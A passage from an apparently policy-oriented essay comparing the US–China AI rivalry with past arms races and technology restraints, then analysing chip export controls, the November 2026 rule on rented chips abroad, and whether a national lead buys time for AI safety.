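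The comparison between AI and the atomic bomb is weaker when it comes to who owns the technology and how easily it can be copied. The US government owned the Manhattan Project, so the president could have ordered it to stop, whereas several private companies now develop advanced AI and earn money from it. Atomic bombs are also hard to copy. Soviet spies obtained the American design, but the Soviet Union didn't test its own bomb until four years after Hiroshima, largely because it had to produce the plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model's trained parameters could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

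### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected. Some of them wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion and might release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on whether to make the hydrogen bomb a priority. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members at the meeting opposed such an effort. In the same report, they urged the commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they weren't against nuclear weapons in general.

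Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb whatever the Soviet Union did. They feared it could become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that American work on it would not deter the Soviets, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. If they were right, the two countries were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the United States would gain nothing by building the weapon even if the Soviets built it.

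The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon just as strongly but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test, so the pledge could work even without inspectors. Their proposal is closer to an assurance game, because it depends on each side trusting the other.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, argued that letting the Soviet Union alone have the bomb would be intolerable. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, reportedly asked how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met for about seven minutes with his three main advisers on the question. By one official's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the advisers said yes, he concluded that the United States had no choice.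 But Oppenheimer's group had already argued that the United States should hold back even though the Russians might succeed.

The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union, whose physicists had been working on the idea since 1948, tested a smaller one nine months later and a full-scale bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov's account and the early Soviet start make it less likely that the Soviets would have followed an American example, but they don't show that the United States needed the bomb for its own safety. Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered the offer that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because Truman never made it.

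Acheson's doubt applies to AI too, since one side's restraint may not persuade the other. But the General Advisory Committee noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen use outside war. AI has many civilian uses, so renouncing it could deprive companies of sales and patients of cures. A hydrogen bomb test also sends shock waves and fallout around the world, while training an AI model produces nothing so easy to detect.

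### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and weeks later it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, records that the agency's analysts accepted this claim as fact. The table compares American intelligence forecasts from February 1960 with what later analysis found.

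| Middle of | Actual Soviet launchers | US Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

For mid-1961, the joint forecast was 35 to 50 times too high, partly because of Khrushchev's boasts and Soviet secrecy. Analysts also reasonably assumed that the Soviets would widely deploy their first missile, the SS-6, because they kept testing it. But the SS-6 was too cumbersome, and crews couldn't store its very cold fuel in it for long, so the Soviets deployed only a few and waited for a smaller model.

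American analysts disagreed about what the lack of evidence for Soviet missiles meant. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and they were baffled to find no sign of these workers. The Air Force concluded that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Spy planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to settle the question.

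Each service's forecast also tended to favour its own budget. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. In August 1960 the forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700 launchers, so even the lowest was more than twice the true number. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) adds that officials leaked estimates selectively, and that politicians and the press exaggerated Soviet claims. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that the impression made by Soviet successes caused it. The CIA was defending its own record, but Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if every estimate had been right.

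Better evidence settled the question within about a year. The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 spy-plane flights combined. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September a new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, since published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian), cut the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. It also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250.

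There had been a gap after all, but the United States was ahead, probably from as early as 1959.

### How the mistake affected American spending

Bird and Bird report that, after the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. John F. Kennedy then made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

In March 1961, half a year before the intelligence agencies corrected their figures, Kennedy asked Congress for an extra $650 million of defence spending for the following year. His *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961) requested 29 submarines armed with Polaris missiles instead of 19, and factories that could make Minuteman missiles twice as fast. He described the extra capacity as insurance, because there were "great uncertainties as to the future capabilities of others", and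 didn't mention a missile gap by name.

Kennedy had other reasons for the build-up. According to the defence review behind his request, published by the Office of the Historian, American bombers sat on about 60 unprotected bases, and destroying about a dozen sites could cut the forces off from their commanders. Those weaknesses were real, though far less urgent against four missiles than against 200. The mistake helps explain the build-up, but nobody can say how much would have happened without it.

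The build-up also continued after the correction. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy in December 1962 to take the number of strategic weapons that seemed necessary, "double it and buy it". In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines. He still believed that security meant preparing for the worst plausible case, but he now also thought each superpower's build-up forced the other to react.

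Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, disagreed, arguing that a government that expects its rival to grow stronger may or may not respond, depending on what it would have to give up (Wohlstetter, 1974). McNamara himself had cited the growth of Soviet missile forces as a reason not to build a large missile defence. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built up whether the United States did or not. If the critics were right, fear of a rival gives leaders a reason to spend but does not force them to.

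Officials judging China's AI programme face some of the same problems. They can't see unreleased models or most military systems, and the agencies and companies that would gain from a larger effort also help to assess the threat. People can easily mistake a forecast of what a rival could do for a forecast of what it will do. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives a later example. In 1999, an official American estimate was that Iran "could" test an intercontinental missile in the second half of the following decade, but Iran did not test one in that period.

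But AI companies sell many of their models or publish them for anyone to download, so an American laboratory can test a Chinese model on the day it comes out, while the Air Force had no such access to Soviet missiles. Correcting an overestimate of a rival is also less useful in AI. A government that learns its rival has only four missiles can save money by building fewer of its own, since missiles earn nothing. An AI company that learns its rival is far behind still has a reason to improve its model, because customers want a better one.

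### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had reason to discourage the development of weapons that poorer countries could afford.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not require routine inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

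The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had stopped.

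The United States kept to the ban on biological weapons for decades without being able to check whether the Soviet Union did the same, which shows that a state can hold back from a weapon while a rival may be building it. But it appeared to give up little, because its leaders thought biological weapons added almost nothing to their existing arsenal. The treaty had no inspections that could have reassured the Soviets or exposed their cheating. The Soviet programme grew into the largest of its kind in history, and its known victims were Soviet citizens.

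Commercial secrecy has since become one of the obstacles to inspections for biological weapons. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because visits to drug and biotechnology companies might reveal trade secrets. AI developers guard their methods just as closely. A weapons laboratory can also pass for a vaccine factory, much as a data centre can serve both military and commercial users. The main difference is that few governments would now dismiss AI as slow, unreliable and unnecessary, as Nixon's advisers could dismiss biological weapons.

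### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or genes from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Paul Berg of Stanford University, who led the group, had already put off one of his own experiments because colleagues feared it might spread cancer.

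The pause lasted about seven months, and there is no well-documented case of a laboratory breaking it, although the scientists were competing for discoveries and prizes. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the scientists ruled out the most dangerous experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on these rules in 1976, then loosened them as years passed without an accident.

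Several things made restraint easier. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and most of them relied on public grants that a funder could withdraw. The researchers might have been the first people infected by whatever they created, and many feared that if they did nothing, politicians would impose worse rules. The pause was short and applied to everyone, so nobody expected to lose a discovery to a rival who carried on.

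Few companies can build the most advanced AI either, and some of their researchers want to slow down. But those companies depend on customers and investors rather than public grants. The best closed models also lead open-weight ones by only about four months, so a company that paused alone for seven months could lose its whole advantage.

Biology soon became commercial as well. Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs with recombinant DNA, opened in 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists should agree on how to regulate a new field while most of them still worked for public institutions, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research. Companies already dominate AI research, so by Berg's standard it is already late to agree on how to regulate it.

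### Other technologies that people delayed or gave up

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, disputes the idea that nobody can slow a valuable technology. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), she lists many technologies that people have restricted or avoided, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

Genetically modified crops are a closer comparison to AI than biological weapons are, because private companies own and profit from them. Public opposition has kept the crops out of most European fields since the 1990s. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted them anyway, so the opposition protected European consumers from a product they didn't want but didn't stop companies from developing it. This kind of restraint helps only if the danger stays where the technology is used, so it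 would do little for Europeans if an American or Chinese AI system escaped its developer's control.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how often restraint happens, partly because a technology that nobody built is easy to overlook. People can also overestimate restraint, since a government may claim credit for giving up something that was expensive or didn't work. Sweden is a more convincing case. It had the expertise to build nuclear weapons and, with the Soviet Union close by, a reason to do so, but it gave up the idea in the 1960s. Cost, opposition at home and the expectation of American help in a war all contributed.

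Grace's and Maas's examples can't show how often restraint succeeds, because both writers went looking for cases of it. In a 2019 study of nuclear arms control, Maas also argued that organised groups of experts can help bring about agreements. Experts helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons but failed to persuade Truman to renounce the hydrogen bomb, which the military wanted far more.

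Most technologies that people successfully restrained lacked AI's combination of military value, commercial value and ease of copying. Strong encryption software had all three. The US government treated it as a weapon and restricted its export, but copies spread over the internet in the 1990s, software companies complained about lost sales, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions. But encryption never threatened its makers, so they had little reason to want the limits to work, whereas an AI developer that feared its own product would have a reason.

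## Are the United States and China racing for the same goal?

The US and Chinese governments both want to lead in AI, but their official plans are mostly about using it, selling it and making the chips it runs on. Neither has published a plan to reach AGI before the other. Several leading companies in both countries do say they are trying to build AGI, so the companies may be racing to AGI even if their governments are not. A government could misjudge its rival's goals in AI, as American officials misjudged the number of Soviet missiles in 1960.

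### What American officials mean by winning

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" and opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, which his September order had renamed. He justified the new name in the order, which Hindustan Times reprinted, by citing what "today's frontier systems" can already do. His claim is therefore not a promise to build a machine that far surpasses people.

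The White House describes its July 2025 action plan as more than 90 measures for winning the race, according to *Белый дом* on the news site 1news.az. The plan gives a fairly commercial account of the prize, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and gains economic and military benefits. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, spoke in 2025 of measuring success by American companies' share of the world market for AI chips and models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, similarly stressed growth, scientific discovery and competitiveness in a September 2026 speech at the United Nations, and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

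Some American officials have called openly for a race to AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Congress has not set one up. The government has announced more than $5 billion for its largest comparable effort, the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use AI in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing.

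Selling American technology everywhere also partly conflicts with keeping China behind. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company can ship China no more than half as many of each product as it ships to American customers.

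Ten months later John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, declared that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Both statements can be true because the newest chips remain banned. But a government convinced that AGI was close and would decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its rival the second-best chips. The officials who allowed the sales presumably expect a slower contest, in which keeping Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia matters more than delaying them by a few months.

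### What the Chinese government says it wants

China's main AI policy is called "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told ministries and local governments to spread AI through research, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It set targets for AI agents and other AI applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but did not define how officials should measure penetration. Because the targets are for the use of AI, officials could meet them with today's models, and inventing a better model would not in itself count towards them.

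In October 2025, the Communist Party adopted recommendations for the 2026–30 five-year plan, which also call for AI Plus across the economy. Their strongest language calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in computer chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other technologies that foreign governments could cut off.

President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that Chinese AI should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. That July he asked whether every province really needed to build up AI, computing power and electric cars, which suggests that he does not want as much AI as possible regardless of the downsides. The Daily Jagran reports that in July 2026 Xi said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large developing economies.

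Xi's calls for cooperation also serve China's interests. A country that is behind has good reason to ask the one ahead to share, and a developing country that builds its public services on free Chinese models may keep buying Chinese technology. China's government also wants to lead, as its 2017 plan made clear. Xi said in 2018 that AI would help China gain the initiative in global technological competition.

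The best official evidence of Chinese interest in AGI is an April 2023 statement in which the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The statement came five months after the release of ChatGPT, so either reading is plausible.

China's conduct fits the emphasis on self-reliance. In 2025 its regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which the United States allowed them to buy, and pushed them towards Chinese chips. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have let its companies buy every chip they could get. But a government pursuing AGI might also discourage these purchases if it expected a long race and wanted a domestic chip industry that no other country could shut down.

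### What Chinese laboratories say they want

Chinese developers describe their goals much as American ones do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI, which he thought might take two, five or ten years. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and later that year he called AGI only a step towards superintelligence. The start-up Zhipu has long described AGI as its mission.

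Stating such goals helps companies attract ambitious researchers and investors, so their budgets are better evidence of what they intend. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years, a serious commitment, though Amazon alone invested more than that in 2025. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American companies devoted huge amounts of computing power to next-generation research, while Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve customers. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%.

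A race to AGI is therefore only one of several contests between the two countries.

| Contest | What counts as winning | American evidence | Chinese evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Building it first | Goals of leading companies; the 2024 commission's proposal | Goals of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu |
| Adoption | Getting the most use out of AI | Genesis Mission; the Pentagon's 30-day target | AI Plus targets |
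| Industry | Making the chips and running the data centres | Action plan; export controls | Five-year plan; pressure to buy Chinese chips |
| Standards | Having other countries build on your technology | Promotion of American chips and models abroad | Open-weight models; the BRICS proposal |

Only the first contest could end with one side winning outright. In the others, a country that falls behind can catch up, and its companies have no special reason to skip safety tests to finish a month ahead.

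### Is the race to AGI a Western story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence doesn't support the claim that China is racing the United States to AGI or superintelligence. He says the claim comes largely from American companies, policy analysts and politicians, who have used it to oppose regulation and to justify building faster. China's government has focused on economic uses of AI and on controlling it at home.

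Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a reason why a government might sensibly choose adoption over AGI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares two theories of how technology changes the balance of power. In one, a country rises by dominating a new industry and taking its profits. Ding thinks that spreading a general-purpose technology widely through the economy matters more, which depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers.

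Ding's main case is the late nineteenth century. Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific of the new industries, but the United States became the leading economy because its firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan took a large share of the markets for computer chips and consumer electronics without overtaking the United States. He has also found that China ranks much lower for adopting new technology than for inventing it. If he is right, AI Plus addresses China's main weakness, and a lead of a few months in the best model will do little for either country.

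Some researchers who read Chinese scientific sources argue the opposite. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argue that China is pursuing AGI by several routes, including robots that learn from the physical world and systems modelled on the brain, and that Americans who count only large language models miss much of this work. Zhu Songchun, who heads a government-funded institute for general AI in Beijing, urged the government in 2023 to give AGI the status that China's nuclear weapon and satellite programmes had in the 1960s. The government has not publicly adopted his proposal.

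Leopold Aschenbrenner argued instead in *Situational Awareness* that even if China's leaders did not yet take AGI seriously, they would make an enormous effort once they did. This forecast is hard to test because it is consistent with a lack of activity now. But it has become somewhat less convincing. China's leaders have watched American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI, and have had DeepSeek's founder explain the idea at home, yet they still put most of their official effort into adoption and chips.

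If the Chinese government began racing to build AGI first, there would probably be visible signs. It might gather scarce chips into a single national project, stop its best laboratories from publishing their models, or restrict their researchers' travel. In 2025, officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers against travelling to the United States. But Chinese companies have kept releasing powerful open-weight models, which would make little sense in a race that only the first to finish can win. On present evidence, some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the state is supporting them mainly for other reasons. Companies such as DeepSeek could still build AGI even if the Politburo doesn't share that goal.

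Other countries mostly want to adopt AI and be less dependent on others for it. The European Union is subsidising large computing centres and wants its industries to use more AI, partly to depend less on American companies. Britain wants to develop AI as well as buy it, and South Korea's government hopes to rank third in the world. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are using cheap energy and state money to host data centres, and India subsidises computing power for its own developers. Malaysia has also become a major host for data centres. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). None of these countries has announced a serious attempt to reach AGI before the United States, and they matter to the rivalry mostly because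 they decide whose chips and models to use.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Even if the race began as a story, as Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, it may become real. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, warned that race language carries dangers even when no race exists. It frames AI as something to win, which makes it harder to discuss how people should use it. It can also start a race, because when American leaders say they must beat China, Chinese leaders learn that the United States intends to dominate the technology, and they speed up in case it succeeds. American leaders then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right.

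Edemilson Paraná's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, makes the same argument. He notes that OpenAI has called AI a race that America "can and must win" while asking for help with infrastructure and policy. He thinks American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, and that Chinese advances then convince Washington that more restrictions are needed. A Chinese state magazine has an interest in blaming American language, but Paraná also writes that the technological rivalry is real.

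The effects of race talk are hard to separate from the effects of action. If an American president gives a speech about winning and also bans chip exports, and China then builds more chip factories, the ban is the more likely reason. The argument that talk itself drives the race would be much stronger if internal Chinese documents cited American speeches as a reason to speed up, or if Chinese spending rose after bursts of race talk that brought no new restrictions. A third test would compare countries that face similar competition but talk about it differently.

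So far the evidence is suggestive at best. China's 2017 AI plan followed an American government report on AI and the victories of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over champions of the board game Go. American officials then cited the Chinese plan as a reason to act. But AlphaGo was a real achievement, and China would have noticed it regardless of how Americans talked. China's push for its own chips also began before the idea of an AI race became popular. The government set up a large investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first major American controls on AI chips.

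There is better evidence for the narrower claim that race language affects policy in the country where people use it. Trump's December 2025 order gave the race as a reason to limit state regulation of AI. Such language can lead to fewer rules for American companies even if Chinese leaders never hear it.

### How far behind is China?

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that, since 2023, Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch combines results from dozens of tests into one scale so that it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It then measures the time between an American model first reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it.

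Epoch's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months measures something slightly different. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, but the American company Meta released some of the earlier ones. The two estimates also cover different periods. Both count only released models, so if an American company keeps its best system private for three months, the real gap is wider than it looks. Developers can also tune models to do well on familiar benchmarks. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on large numbers of Claude's answers. Such training could raise a model's scores to a level its developer might not have reached alone.

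The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If an ability doubles every eight months, a follower eight months behind has half as much of it as the leader. If progress speeds up until the ability doubles every four months, the same eight-month lag leaves the follower with a quarter as much.

The gap in computing power is wider. A 2025 study by Epoch researchers found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a worldwide list of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Those shares are rough, because the list covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total as of March 2025 and companies in both countries keep some of their machines secret. The shares are also based on where the computers are, not who uses them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American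 think tank, that chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

Chinese models have stayed only about seven months behind American ones on average, though China has about a fifth of America's computing power. Copying helps explain this, because an idea is much easier to reproduce than to discover. Chinese engineers have also become very good at getting the most out of limited hardware. But computing power also determines how many customers a company can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once, so two countries with equally good models could still get very different amounts of work out of them.

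### How the chip controls are meant to work

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the purpose is to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Limiting production depends on restricting the machines that make chips, some of which only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. Having fewer and slower chips should limit Chinese companies to fewer experiments, smaller models and fewer users.

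These controls work by limiting the number of chips China can get, so a few smuggled chips don't defeat them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Smuggling at the upper end of that range would seriously weaken the controls.

Both sides cite DeepSeek. The model it released in January 2025 came close to the best American ones, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia designed to fit the first version of the rules, and Liang had said a few months earlier that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. His complaint is good evidence that the controls were making DeepSeek's work harder. They may have set China back by some months, but nobody can observe how far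 Chinese models would have come without them. They have probably also given Chinese companies more reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which could weaken the controls in the long run.

Chinese companies also got round the ban, apparently legally, by renting time on the best chips in other countries instead of buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the largest importers of AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

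### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence from anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to a Chinese company. The rule covers companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China, Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

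National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance" at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's rating is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is

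989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

and about 760 of them reach the limit. That agrees with the estimate of 750 that The Vanguard USA reports. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 chips, which is also right for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, because each is more than twice as powerful.

That cluster is small by current standards, but still useful. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model behind its January 2025 release, on chips with the same processing power as an H100. The same training would take about five months on 750 of those chips. A company under the limit could therefore repeat the leading Chinese work of late 2024, but would struggle to train a frontier model of late 2026. It might also rent chips from several unlinked data centres, although splitting one large training run between them would be difficult.

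If the Institute for Progress's estimate is right, the rule could remove at most about 25% of China's AI computing power. If China's total would otherwise double every year, that loss would set it back about five months. The effect on the best models could be larger, because Chinese companies rent abroad to get the chips they can't have at home. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on banned Blackwell chips, but nobody has confirmed this.

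The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It formally abolishes a Biden-era system of worldwide licences that the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that this also removes the control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced models. The American effort therefore now depends even more on chips.

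The rule could be challenged in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that selling computing time was a service outside its rules, and it had supported a bill to give it power over such sales, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its 2023 rules already covered them. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) includes the unusual detail that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

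Domestic politics seems to explain the timing of the US chip rule better than any news about Chinese AI. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a Commerce Department "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden administration, linked the rule to the scandal that led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign a week earlier. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of overstretching national security and breaking understandings between the two countries, and promised "necessary measures".

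### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The strongest safety argument for such controls is that a country well ahead of its rival can slow down and still stay ahead. Aschenbrenner thought the most dangerous period would come when AI began to speed up its own development. He argued that a country with a lead of a year or two could stop for some months to make its systems safe without losing that lead, while one with a two-month lead could not stop at all. Dario Amodei of Anthropic applied this to chips in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), arguing that denying them to China would give democracies a buffer of perhaps a few years in which to build powerful AI more carefully. Anthropic would also gain from weaker Chinese competitors, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

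The race models mostly support the idea, since a leader with a larger advantage can take more precautions without losing. But each player in those models makes its own decisions, while a country's lead is shared by competing companies. If Chinese AI models are seven months behind but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within weeks of one another, any of the three that slowed down alone would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese company caught up. A national lead gives developers time only if something, such as a law or an agreement, makes all the American companies slow down together.

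The leading country must also be willing to use its extra time for safety. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also promised not to let anyone slow it. If American companies use a longer lead to move even faster, the chip controls will not have made AI any safer.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A state would race only if it thought superintelligence would be militarily decisive, but then its rival would have strong reason to sabotage or attack it first, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control superintelligence. Even if the state won and kept control, whoever commanded the superintelligence would hold so much power that the state's own democracy might not survive.

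Their first point depends on what China believes. If China's leaders don't expect superintelligence to be decisive, they have little reason to start a war over it, but the United States also has less reason to hurry. If they do, an American dash for superintelligence is more urgent and more dangerous. Aschenbrenner's answer would be to build the lead before China's leaders change their minds. That is hard to do unnoticed when the president announces the American lead at a summit chaired by Xi Jinping.

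Chip controls are a milder way to keep a lead than a secret project to build superintelligence, and China has so far responded with economic measures. In 2025, during a wider trade dispute with the United States, it restricted exports of rare earths, which are metals required for many electronics and weapons. China has little reason to attack data centres over controls that set it back by some months, but it might have far more reason if those controls left it facing a rival about to build superintelligence.

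Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. This requires both to fear losing control of the technology more than they value winning the race. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency as reporting that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". A leader can say this without giving anything up, and neither government has yet sacrificed anything valuable because it fears losing control.

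## Can rivals slow down without losing?

Rivals can slow down without losing if each fears a disaster enough to prefer a slower pace, and if each can see in time whether the others are keeping to it. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 quantify these conditions. AI companies and governments made several joint promises that year to take more care, but none limits how fast anyone develops AI.

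### When two firms would hold back

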